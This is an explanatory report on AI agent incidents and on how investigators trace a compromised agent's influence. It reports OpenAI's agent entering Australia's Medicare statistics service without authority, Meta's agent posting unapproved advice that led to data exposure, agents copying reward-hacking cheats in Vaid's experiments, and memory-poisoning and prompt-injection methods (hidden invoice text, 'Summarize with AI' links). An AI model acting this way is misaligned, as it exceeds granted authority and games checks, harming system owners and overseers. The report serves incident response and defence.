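In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, and that it was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health body. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare statistics website, which the government agency Services Australia runs.

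The dates come mainly from government documents that Information Age summarised. Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, gives the date of OpenAI's discovery. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that relies on the Guardian, adds when Services Australia contacted the Australian Signals Directorate and OpenAI.

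| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent enters the statistics service |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovers the entry while reviewing its agents' past activity |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the vulnerability and notify the Australian Signals Directorate |
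| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details |

OpenAI took 54 days to notice the entry and another 30 to report it. It had begun its review after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, not because anything had looked wrong in Australia. OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its handling of the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

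The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, judged the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government's incident procedures, designed and tested for malicious attacks, did not suit a novel incident of this kind. Officials were unsure how novel the incident was, so they did not consider its wider implications early. The Prime Minister's office learned of it nine days after OpenAI's email.

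#### Patient records and written files

The incident was minor when measured by the number of people whose information it exposed. OpenAI's email said its review had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials. Stone writes that the government had also found no evidence of access to patient records, and that the portal was separate from the systems that hold them. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, describe the portal as containing private information, which is hard to reconcile with the other accounts. But they also report that the agent did not access individuals' medical records.

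The agent had also created a small test file on the server and read it back. An intruder who can write files may be able to change them, so even without patient data involved, investigators still had to establish whether the agent had altered any published figures or program files, whether it had left anything that would run later, and whether anyone else had used the same weakness. OpenAI's email reported no evidence of deleted data or continuing access, but the passage Information Age quotes does not mention altered data. No published account suggests that the agent changed any figures, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there were no "broader compromises".

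A statistics service has to be accurate to be useful. If the agent had changed a number on 18 June, researchers and officials could have relied on it for 12 weeks before OpenAI gave anyone a reason to check. Services Australia could look for changes by comparing the server's files with a backup from before that date. It needed the agent's logs, which OpenAI held, to learn what the agent had tried to do.

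Stone argues that this gives AI companies too much power over the response, because they hold almost all the evidence that the affected organisation needs. Lowenstein Sandler also found that, in the incidents Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in July, the company that caused the harm held the main record and reviewed it only after some unrelated event.

#### Whether it was a break-in

*Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reports that archived versions of the website directed the statistics service to an address that required no login. The agent may therefore have needed no workaround to reach the data, and when Martin wrote, neither OpenAI nor the government had released its logs. OpenAI's email describes more than opening a public page, since the agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions, but it also confirms that the agent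 needed no private account or password.

Both accounts could be true. If the controls let anyone in, the agent had technical permission to run instructions on the server but no authority from Services Australia to do so. The dispute matters for criminal liability but less for the investigation, because a file the agent wrote needs the same checking whether the controls let the agent in or it bypassed them.

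Australia's data-breach scheme would not have required OpenAI to report any of this. The scheme applies when a breach of personal information is likely to cause serious harm, and the organisation that holds the information must report it. PM&C therefore recommended that the government consider requiring AI safety reports by set deadlines, including reports of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations but had not yet set a reporting rule or a start date.

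On 10 November, Albanese announced mandatory safeguards. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) reports that they will include breach reporting and independent checks of the most advanced models. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) describes the planned regulator as a direct response to the incident. Information Age expects legislation in 2027.

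### Reporting laws for AI incidents

California and New York have passed laws that require AI developers to report some incidents whether or not they involve personal data. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026 and covers developers of frontier models, which it defines by the very large amount of computation used to train them. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

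SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

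A catastrophic risk involves a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's approach but gives large developers only 72 hours to report.

These laws address what a model did more directly than breach law does. A model that deceives its developer can trigger a report even if it has exposed no data and hurt nobody. But the thresholds are high, and OpenAI would probably not have had to report the Australian incident under either law. The incident caused no known injury and no damage on that scale, and no published account describes the agent deceiving OpenAI to escape its controls.

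Shorter reporting deadlines would have reduced only part of the delay. A 72-hour limit would have expired on 14 August and California's 15-day limit on 26 August, counting from OpenAI's discovery on 11 August. Both dates are well before the email of 10 September. Neither limit would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI looked. A law would need something like HIPAA's standard of reasonable diligence to do that. The reports also go to the state, not to the organisation whose system the agent entered, so Services Australia might have learned nothing from them.

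### Compromises that neither kind of law covers

A wide range of incidents falls under neither kind of law. Breach laws mostly require a report only when an incident involves personal data or harm that matters to investors. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require one only from developers of frontier models, and only when the danger is extreme. A company that merely uses such a model has no reporting duty under either act, whatever its agent does.

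| Compromise | Reportable under breach law? | Reportable under the California or New York AI law? |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers use tokens stolen from the Drift chat agent to copy customers' records | Yes, where the records hold enough personal data to put people at risk | No |
| Invented supplier-records agent replaces sole traders' bank details | Yes, under the GDPR, if it puts them at risk | No |
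| Invented invoice agent approves €294,000 of false invoices | Probably not | No |
| Invented refund agent refuses 400 valid refunds | Doubtful | No |
| OpenAI's agent enters the Australian statistics service | No, if it accessed no personal data | Probably not |

Contracts can cover part of this gap. Lowenstein Sandler suggests that companies check whether their agreements with model providers and testing firms require notice of incidents that start in the supplier's systems and reach the company's own. Services Australia could not have relied on such a clause, because an agent can enter the website of an organisation that has never dealt with the agent's owner.

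Companies with no duty to report can still face lawsuits. Alston & Bird describe a case where Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over a browser agent that shopped in customers' Amazon accounts. The customers had supplied their own passwords, but Amazon had told Perplexity to stop. A court found the access was probably unauthorised despite the customers' consent, although in July 2026 its order was on hold during an appeal. California has passed a law that generally prevents a company from escaping civil liability just because its AI acted autonomously. Criminal liability under the main US computer-crime law is harder to establish because prosecutors must prove knowledge or intent.

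Lawsuits are a weak substitute for notification, however, because the injured party has to know what happened in order to sue. The 400 customers of the invented company each received a polite refusal, and they have no reason to suspect that the agent was compromised unless the company reviews those decisions and tells them.

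## What it means for a compromised agent to have influenced a decision

To find those 400 refusals among all the others, the invented company would first have to decide what counts as influence. An agent influences a decision when it helps cause that decision, whether the agent itself, a person or another agent makes it. Investigators can count such decisions in three ways, and the counts can differ by a factor of hundreds.

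### Three measures

- **Possible influence** covers every decision the agent could have affected during the compromise window, the time from the first moment it could have been compromised until its containment.
- **Reach** covers the decisions for which the suspect material, or something derived from it, was part of what the decision-maker read.
- **Effect** covers the decisions that would have gone differently without the suspect material.

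With P, R and E for the three sets of decisions, each lies inside the one before:

E ⊆ R ⊆ P

This holds only if R includes indirect contact. Suppose a false approval uses up part of the invented agent's €50,000 daily ceiling. As a result, the agent refers a genuine invoice to a clerk that afternoon, and the supplier is paid late. The agent never read the false material while handling the genuine invoice, but it read a running total that the false approval had changed.

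Possible influence overstates the harm because most of an agent's work has nothing to do with the suspect material, but investigators can calculate it on the first day from the authority inventory and the dates of the window. Reach is narrower but still includes cases where the agent read the material and would have done the same without it.

A compromised agent's reach can include material it touched but did not harm, and how much it includes depends partly on the agent's software. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a system called LinEra. When a model writes a memory, LinEra records everything the model could see at the time as a source of that memory. Deleting a source also erases every memory that depends on it. When testers deleted 1% of the turns in a set of conversations, LinEra erased 73.0% of the derived memories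 if the model had summarised whole sessions, but 3.8% if it had summarised four turns at a time. With whole-session summaries, the agent's score on later questions fell from 27.8 to 13.8, so the deletion had evidently destroyed a lot of sound material.

### A false note found after 40 days

In the invented company, text hidden in an invoice adds a false note to the invoice agent's memory. According to the note, a certain supplier confirms its deliveries by telephone, so a missing delivery record is normal. A clerk finds the note 40 working days later. By then the agent has decided on 2,000 invoices, approving 40 a day and referring the rest to staff.

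The logs show that the note was in the text the agent read for 120 of these invoices, all from that supplier and all approved. Investigators then replay these decisions, running each one again with only the note removed. The agent again approves 111 of the invoices, because each has a delivery record. It refers the other nine, which have none, to a person.

| Measure in the invented case | Count | Evidence needed |
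|---|---|---|
| Exposed personal records | 0 | Logs of data leaving the company |
| Possible influence | 2,000 | The dates of the window and a list of the agent's decisions |
| Reach | 120 | A record of what the agent read before each decision |
| Effect | 9 | Replay of the 120 |

A breach team would report zero, since no personal record left the company. Reporting 2,000 would overstate the effect by a factor of more than 200. If the logs had not recorded which notes the agent read, the investigators could not have narrowed the 2,000 to 120 and would have had to replay all 2,000.

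The note changed 7.5% of the decisions it reached, but other material can change a far larger share. Lin and colleagues list an attack called InjecMEM, which achieved the attacker's aim in 76.6% of the cases where the agent retrieved the planted memory and in 35.6% of all cases. The agent therefore retrieved the memory in a little under half of all cases. Investigators can't assume that compromised material always changes the same share of the decisions it reaches.

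### Why a log cannot supply the comparison

Whether a compromise influenced a decision depends on what the agent would have done without it. Even a complete log of what the agent read and did doesn't establish this. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) observes that organisations rarely ask for the beliefs behind an agent's choices or record them with the decision. In its experiments, agents received identical numerical evidence under different framings. In all three domains tested, they reached a positive conclusion most often when the framing agreed with the model's existing beliefs, and least often when it went against them. A reader of any single analysis could not have seen this pattern, which appeared only when the researchers compared runs.

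The result of a replay also depends on which outputs investigators compare. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), researchers prompted agents to find support for a hypothesis. The prompt hardly changed one agent's numerical estimates, but that agent's written conclusions followed it almost completely. The invoice agent in the invented example also writes notes that purchasing staff use in negotiations. A replay that compared only approvals would miss a note that had become too favourable to the supplier.

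Chance adds a further difficulty, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. Lin and colleagues note that one method of replaying an agent's work from a clean state assumes that the run is deterministic or that its randomness is fixed. Otherwise, investigators need to run each decision many times. If the agent approves an invoice in a share p₁ of runs with the note and a smaller share p₀ without it, the probability that the note caused a given approval is at least

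(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

If 90% of invoices are approved with the note and 60% without it, that probability is at least one third. The company can estimate how many approvals the note caused across many such invoices, but it can't always say which ones. Investigators have tools for making such estimates, but each estimate depends on a comparison with something that did not happen.

### Actions and altered records

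The nine approvals are direct actions, the simplest route of influence to trace, because the accounts system lists each one under the agent's name. They also altered records by changing each invoice's status to "approved", and the invented company's treasury clerk plans its cash from approved invoices. If she postponed another supplier's payment because the nine invoices had left too little money, the false note also influenced her decision, although she never saw it.

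Containing the agent does not end this kind of influence. Disabling its credential stops new approvals, but a false status or a wrong bank account stays in the system until someone corrects it. Decisions that rely on the false information can come well after the compromise window ends, so P has to include them too.

### Advice that people follow

Advice is harder to trace because the resulting action appears under somebody else's name. In March 2026, The Information reported on an incident at Meta, using internal communications and an incident report. A software engineer had asked an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question on an internal forum, and the agent posted an answer there without the engineer's approval. According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), an employee acted on the inaccurate answer, and for almost two hours staff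 could see company and user data they were not authorised to view. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

Meta confirmed the incident and denied that anyone had mishandled user data. Its spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, told The Verge that the agent had only answered a question, that the employee knew the answer came from a bot, and that further checks by the engineer would have prevented the incident. Meta has an interest in stressing the human's part. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* adds that Meta's internal report mentioned other, unspecified issues that contributed to the exposure. A source had seen no evidence that anyone took advantage of the access.

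Some commentary goes beyond these facts. ComplexDiscovery's *When the Agent Goes Off-Script* states that the agent itself exposed the data, which conflicts with Meta's account. VentureBeat treats the incident as a failure of identity controls, though it acknowledges that no forensic explanation is public. Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, gave an interpretation closer to the reported events. In ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, he said the agent needed no special access and "just needed a human to trust its output."

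By Meta's account, a list of the agent's actions would contain one forum post, and the change that exposed the data would be listed as the employee's. Clayton may well be right that more checks would have prevented the incident, but that does not rule out the agent's influence. An event can have several causes, where removing any one of them would have prevented it. The other issues in Meta's report may have been further causes of this kind. For the same reason, investigators can't expect percentages of responsibility for an incident to add up to 100.

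People are also unreliable at reporting an agent's influence on them. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a randomised trial in which 50 specialists in causal analysis worked with an AI coding agent and recommended whether to continue a policy. At each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would make an honest case for. The specialists didn't know about the coin flip. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments when justifying their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent at all. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. An investigator who relied on interviews would therefore miss most of this influence.

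### Stored memory

Companies are already trying to plant lasting preferences in other people's AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies, in industries including finance, health and legal services. Many of the companies put the prompts behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a ready-made request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. All the companies were real businesses, including one that sold security products.

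These figures count attempts. Microsoft did not measure how many assistants stored the instruction or how many recommendations changed because of it. It reports that success varied between assistants and over time, and that its own assistant, Copilot, no longer showed several behaviours reported earlier. Its example of a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud provider on a poisoned assistant's advice is hypothetical. A company whose staff clicked such a link would have to check whether their assistants stored anything before it could estimate even the attack's reach.

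Lin and colleagues identify two properties besides persistence that distinguish stored memory from ordinary input. Memory accumulates, so a group of slightly biased entries can shift an agent's behaviour before any one entry looks suspicious. It also spreads through shared stores and messages between agents.

Replay can miss an agent's false memories when several of them have the same effect. Suppose the invented agent's memory held two false notes about the same supplier, each sufficient to make it approve an invoice without a delivery record. Investigators who removed one note at a time would see no change and conclude that neither had any influence. Only a replay with both notes removed would show that the nine approvals depended on them.

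An entry can also change as the agent copies it. Lin and colleagues cite work by Mao and colleagues in which a user made a claim in one session and researchers tested the agent in another. The agent's stored notes sometimes expressed the claim more confidently than the user had. Deleting the original entry may not remove its influence, because summaries, search indexes, shared stores and lessons the agent has drawn from it can preserve the content. In the invented case, if the agent had condensed the false note into a general rule that telephone confirmation is enough, the rule would affect decisions about every supplier, and searching the logs for the note's wording would miss them.

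### Other agents

One agent can influence others without sending them instructions. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether agents copy another agent's cheating, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models. Each agent received a programming problem with one visible test that expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed that test. The rules forbade writing code to satisfy particular tests. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

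When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of the code that members had submitted. The record labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. By the formula for replay, the accepted cheat caused at least 96% of the cheating among agents who saw it.

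But the answer depends heavily on how often agents cheat without an example. In another experiment with the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 44% of agents cheated when the record showed no accepted cheat, and 96% when it showed one. By the formula, at least 54% of the cheating among agents who saw an accepted cheat was due to the teammate's example, so up to 46% might have happened anyway. Vaid traced much of the spontaneous cheating in teams to a sentence telling agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. An investigator who attributed every cheat that followed an example to that example would overstate its influence.

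Rejecting a cheat didn't remove its influence. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 agents (34%) cheated after seeing the cheat in the record, where it was nearly always marked as rejected. Adding a note that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In the invented company, another agent that read the history could still copy a wrong approval that a clerk had caught and cancelled, so investigators should include cancelled approvals when they calculate reach.

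Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in every network. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The share of agents who cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. The effect lasted longer within a single conversation, where agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for those who hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the 70% figure fell to 39%.

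Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the rates are weak evidence of how often cheating would start in an accounts department. Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A company could therefore find that the same bad example influenced one of its agents but not another.

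### Models trained on the output

An agent's influence can outlast it if a company trains another model on the agent's past work. Suppose the invented company trained a small model on the 2,000 decisions, including the nine wrong approvals, to sort incoming invoices before anyone looked at them. To measure the effect of those nine, the company would have to train a second model without them and compare how both sorted every later invoice. The nine examples might make no difference, or they might train the model to treat this supplier's invoices as needing no delivery records.

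Vaid considers it an open problem whether an accepted cheat that enters a training set or a shared memory causes lasting misconduct. The closest evidence that Lin and colleagues report concerns agents that turn past work into reusable skills and later derive new skills from those. In a study by Shang and colleagues, removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance. Also removing every skill derived from them recovered more, but not all of it. If training behaves similarly, deleting the nine examples afterwards would not be enough.

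### Right decisions, willing approvers and missing warnings

A compromised agent can influence a decision without making it wrong. To look for errors, the invented company could check whether it owed the money on each of the 120 invoices that the false note reached.

| Invented invoices | Company owed the money | Company did not owe it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision changes on replay | 2 | 7 |
| Decision stays the same | 108 | 3 |

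The company lost seven payments because of the note. The note also led the agent to approve two invoices for goods that had arrived without anyone recording the delivery. Those two payments were right, but the agent made them for a corrupted reason and skipped a check that the finance director required, so they count as influenced decisions but not as losses. The three wrong payments in the bottom row were duplicates that the agent would have missed even without the note. The company should try to recover that money, but removing the note would not prevent such mistakes in future.

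A corrupted reason can matter even when the decision stays the same. For example, the agent may have cited the false note when approving an invoice that had a delivery record. Replaying the decision would show no change in the approval, but an auditor who read the agent's explanation might conclude that the company had agreed to telephone confirmations. The explanation would then influence the auditor's decision, which needs its own comparison.

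A person who would have agreed anyway poses a different problem, because nobody can rerun a person with the advice removed. Randomised trials can at least give a rate for a group. In the trial by Herdağdelen and colleagues, the specialists would have matched the coin flip half the time without any influence, and they matched it 86% of the time. If none of them chose an option because the agent opposed it, the agent changed 36 of every 100 decisions, and 50 of the 86 that matched its advice would have been the same anyway. That estimate compares the agent's advice with no influence. If the agent had argued for the opposite option instead, 72 of every 100 decisions would have been different. Investigators therefore have to state what they are comparing the suspect advice with. Even then, the trial can't show whether one particular purchasing manager at the invented company would have accepted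 the same price without the advice.

Omissions are the hardest to count, because an action that never happened leaves no entry. Suppose the invented company had also asked its agent to warn purchasing staff whenever a supplier's prices rose by more than 5%, and a second false note listed this supplier's increases as already agreed by those staff. The agent sends no warning, and the staff renew the contract at the higher price. The list of 2,000 invoice decisions doesn't include the renewal, so even the broadest measure misses it unless investigators also list what the agent should have done. They can list the missing price warnings by applying the 5% rule to the old invoices. For an instruction to refer "anything unusual", they would have to judge what the agent should have noticed, already knowing about the fraud.

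## How investigators trace an agent's actions and their effects

In the hypothetical case of the false note, investigators relied on a log of which notes the agent had read, which nobody could have created afterwards. Goli (2026), in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI*, warns that without a record of what an agent took in, investigators can reconstruct what it did but can't reliably establish what influenced it.

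### The records investigators need

For each action, a useful log covers six things. The table gives an invented approval as an example.

| What to record | Entry for one approval by the invented invoice agent | What investigators can't do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Who delegated the task | The head of accounts payable, under the grant of 1 June | Judge whether the agent had the authority |
| Which agent and version acted | Invoice agent, session 4, with that day's model, instructions and tools | Replay the decision |
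| What it read | The invoice, the purchase order and two notes from memory, with their exact text | List the possible causes |
| Which tools it called | "Approve invoice", with the supplier, the amount and the rule that allowed it | Explain why the controls let it through |
| What changed | Invoice status, from "received" to "approved" | Restore the earlier state |
| What came next | The treasury clerk opened the list of approved invoices at 2 p.m. | Find later decisions to check |

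Goli, an engineer at the bank Capital One, advises that software outside the model should decide whether to allow each action and record the decision with the policy version and any human approval. Goli also wants the record to show whether a document influenced a decision, but a log can only list the documents that might have influenced it. Investigators would have to replay the decision later to test whether they did.

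The last row is the hardest to fill because the invented company can log who opens the list of approved invoices, but not who repeats a figure from it in a meeting.

### Linking each action to a grant

A log of actions doesn't always show which task each action served. Suppose an invoice agent is working on one task for the head of accounts payable and another for the purchasing manager, and six log entries appear under the agent's name within a minute. If the log doesn't record the task, each entry could belong to either one, so there are 2⁶ = 64 ways to assign them.

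Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, prove that such a log can't settle which division is right. Let E be the events, C the links that show which event triggered which, A the details of each event, D the delegations, and M the assignment of events to delegations. Ordinary logging keeps the first three and drops the rest:

F(E, C, A, D, M) = (E, C, A)

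Two different assignments therefore produce the same log. The proof is short because it assumes that the details in A reveal nothing about the delegation, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. If the log recorded the person behind each request, as some tokens allow, investigators could distinguish the head's work from the purchasing manager's, but they still couldn't distinguish two tasks that the head had set on the same morning.

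Mishra and Sharad, of the log-analysis company Splunk, propose software called a gateway that sits between agents and their tools. The gateway gives every delegation an identifier, links it to the signed-in person who made the delegation, and attaches it to each tool call. If an agent delegates further, the new identifier points back to the old one. Every log entry must contain the time, an entry number, the delegation, the person, the agent, the tool, and the type of action, such as read, write, share or invoke. If the gateway can't identify the delegation, it records "unknown" so the gap is visible.

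With these fields, investigators can answer three questions directly:

- What did agents read, change or share under this delegation, including any delegations made from it?
- Which agents acted, and which actions came from sub-agents?
- Did anything leave the organisation?

These questions resemble the ones a breach team asks, and they cover what an agent touched but not what it influenced. The required fields don't include the document an agent read or the value it changed, so the invented company would have to add both. A search limited to one delegation can also miss a cause. If the agent stored the false note while working for the purchasing manager and used it while working for the head, the approval and its cause would have different identifiers.

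To evaluate the model, Mishra and Sharad simulated 10,000 users and 100,000 agents, and compared the gateway with three ways of guessing which events belonged together. The gateway labels each event it handles with the delegation it belongs to, so its perfect score follows from the design, and the test measures how badly guessing does. One method groups events by trace, a chain of calls that triggered one another. It recovered a median of 6% of a delegation's events when agents read from several tools in parallel, and 4% when they often retried failed steps. A typical delegation was split into 35 unconnected pieces in the first workflow and 55 in the second. In a third workflow, with sub-agents, one guessing method left 10,856 groupings that fitted the log, though the paper's text and table disagree about which method it was.

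A smaller test with real tool calls produced about 70,000 events. The gateway added 247 bytes to each event and less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of calls. Investigators could answer their questions with at most three query operations, compared with up to 14 when they had to match separate logs. The gateway does not help them trace actions that bypass it, such as those of an agent running on an employee's own computer.

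### Why an agent's own explanation is weak evidence

Investigators can't rely on an agent's own explanation of why it approved an invoice. A language model keeps no record of the calculation behind an earlier decision, so it writes a plausible answer from whatever it can read when asked. In the invented example, the agent will probably cite the false note as a good reason if the note is still in its memory. If someone has deleted the note, the agent may give a different reason that played no part in the decision.

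Reasoning that the agent wrote at the time is better evidence, but an attacker may have supplied it. *MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examines an attack that uses ordinary conversation to plant examples of reasoning in an agent's memory, so that the agent follows them later. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an agent mistook an attacker's command to delete files for a user preference and stored it. An investigator who trusted the agent's account would have blamed the user.

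An explanation is still useful as a lead. If the invented agent mentions telephone confirmations, investigators can look for where that idea entered its memory. They should then rely on records that the agent couldn't write. Mishra and Sharad treat labels supplied by an agent as untrusted hints. If a label contradicts what the gateway observed, the gateway's observation takes precedence, and the log can keep the contradiction as a warning sign.

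### Walking backward and forward through a graph

Samuel King and Peter Chen of the University of Michigan introduced the basic tracing method for ordinary computers in 2003, with a tool called BackTracker. It logs events in which one thing affects another, such as a program reading a file, and links them in a dependency graph. Each arrow in the graph points from one item to another that it could have affected. An administrator who finds a suspicious file can follow the arrows backward to see how the intruder got in. Logging slowed a busy test machine by 9% and produced 1.2 gigabytes of data a day.

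The backward walk starts from the harm and reads the log from the latest event to the earliest. Each item x in the graph has a time limit τ(x), after which nothing that happened to it could have contributed to the harm. For an event at time t in which u affected v, the rule is

if v is in the graph and t < τ(v), add u with τ(u) = t

The forward walk starts from the entry point and reads the log from earliest to latest. Here τ(x) is the first moment at which x could have been affected:

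if u is in the graph and t > τ(u), add v with τ(v) = t

An item already in the graph keeps the time it was first assigned. The backward walk finds possible causes, and the forward walk finds possible effects. *Analyzing Intrusions Using Operating System* covers both directions and ways to decide which parts of a graph to examine first.

For an AI agent, the items in the graph are documents, sessions, stored notes, approvals and people's decisions. Suppose the hypothetical agent handles four invoices in one day, and invoice A contains the hidden text.

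| Time | Event in the invented company |
|---|---|
| 9 a.m. | Session 1 reads invoice A, writes note 1 to memory and approves A |
| 10 a.m. | Session 2 reads invoice B and the memory, writes note 2 and approves B |
| 11 a.m. | Session 3 reads invoice C and the memory, writes note 3 and approves C |
| 12 noon | Session 4 reads invoice D and the memory, and approves D |
| 2 p.m. | The treasury clerk reads the four approvals and postpones another payment |

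If the memory counts as one item, the graph has 14: four invoices, four sessions, the memory, four approvals and the clerk's decision. A clerk discovers that invoice D had no delivery record. The backward walk from approval D marks ten items, including all four invoices, because every earlier session wrote to the memory that session 4 read. The forward walk from invoice A marks eleven, all except the other three invoices. Over 40 days, the forward walk would mark almost every later decision, so it would narrow the search little more than listing everything the agent could have influenced.

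More detailed logging is the easiest way to narrow the graph. Suppose the log records each note separately and shows that session 4 read notes 1 and 3, while sessions 2 and 3 read none. The backward walk now leaves out invoice B, and the forward walk reaches only approvals A and D and the clerk's decision. But invoices A, C and D remain possible entry points, and the graph can't show which of them mattered.

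### Finding the entry point in the source code

An agent's log usually describes its steps in general terms, such as "searched the knowledge base", but the program behind a step may contain hundreds of places where outside material can enter. Developers need to know which one let in the malicious material before they can close it. In *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents*, Cai, Kim and Liu (2026) built a tool, Origin, that links the logged step to the entry point in the code. Origin defines the entry point as the function call that first returned the malicious material, and reports its name, file and line number.

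In one case, a research agent called GPT-Researcher produced a false report from a poisoned document. From the log, the source appeared to be the knowledge base. But the source code contained 1,895 calls that could have brought in outside data, and 1,518 remained after those inconsistent with the log were ruled out. Checking these by hand would have taken hours.

Origin first uses taint analysis, which marks the data that each call returns and follows it through the program's variables. Developers label the functions that exchange data with outside sources or the agent's own stores. These made up 2.4% to 8.9% of functions in the programs tested. Origin spreads the labels along the paths that the data takes. It then uses nine rules to sort every function on those paths, labelled or not, into regions by whether it takes in material, plans and acts, recalls from memory, or assembles the text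 that the model reads. An investigator might first query for every path from recalled material through prompt assembly to an action, then pick a start and an end on those paths and query for the lines of code between them.

Cai, Kim and Liu tried Origin on eight attacks against five open-source programs. In each case, it narrowed the candidates to one, which was correct. The first query alone removed 64% to 94% of the data-flow graph. Two standard code-analysis tools found the path in none of the eight cases, even when given the right start and end, and a third partly succeeded in one.

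The researchers used the tool themselves, so these results are little evidence of how an investigator new to it would fare. The four outside participants tested only the labelling. The rules were less accurate than the final result suggests, with precision between 70% and 88%, so the investigator's judgement evidently made up for some of their mistakes.

Origin is designed for programs whose code fixes the order of steps, and excludes agents whose model chooses the next step. It still worked on one program in which a model chose steps in a loop, because the entry point and the harmful effect were both outside the loop. The hypothetical invoice agent chooses its own steps, so Origin would probably not work for it. Even if it did, it would identify only the function that opens attachments, which handled all four invoices. Investigators could tell which invoice was responsible only if the company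 had logged what that function returned. Without those logs, Origin would still show developers where to add logging before the next incident.

### Following influence through rewording and later sessions

A search for the attacker's exact words fails once a model has summarised them. Cai, Wen and Tang (2026) address this in *Ghost in the Agent* with NeuroTaint, which audits an agent's log after the agent has finished its work. The user lists sources, such as tools that read email, and sinks, such as tools that send messages or run code. NeuroTaint builds a graph of how material moved from sources to sinks. When the agent stores material in memory, NeuroTaint saves a label of its origin and restores that label when a later session retrieves the material.

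At each sink, NeuroTaint compares the action with every source that could have reached it, trying the cheapest check first:

1. It looks for a unique code that it added to the source material when the agent read it.
2. It looks for characters that appear in the same order in both texts, and flags a match if they make up at least 15% of the shorter one.
3. It converts both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and flags a match if the similarity is at least 0.60, or 0.85 for material retrieved from a store.
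4. It splits the source into short passages and compares each one, in case a single sentence in a long document mattered.
5. If nothing matches, it replaces the source with neutral text and has a language model predict whether the agent would still have taken the same action.

The last check covers cases where the source changed what the agent did without its wording appearing in the result. In the invented graph, approval D contains nothing from invoice A. NeuroTaint would still flag invoice A if the model predicted that, without note 1, session 4 would have referred invoice D to a person. The model makes this prediction without rerunning the agent, and the confidence score is its own estimate.

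To test NeuroTaint, Cai, Wen and Tang wrote 400 scenarios for 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, a source was meant to influence a sink. NeuroTaint detected the influence in 187 of those 200 and raised 16 false alarms on the other 200. FIDES, a comparison system that largely treats any path from a source to a sink as evidence of influence, detected 108 and raised 106 false alarms, which shows that a path alone is weak evidence. Ten of NeuroTaint's 13 misses involved material that had been reworded repeatedly or had passed through memory. Most of its false alarms came from actions that shared a topic with the source or used facts the model had already learned.

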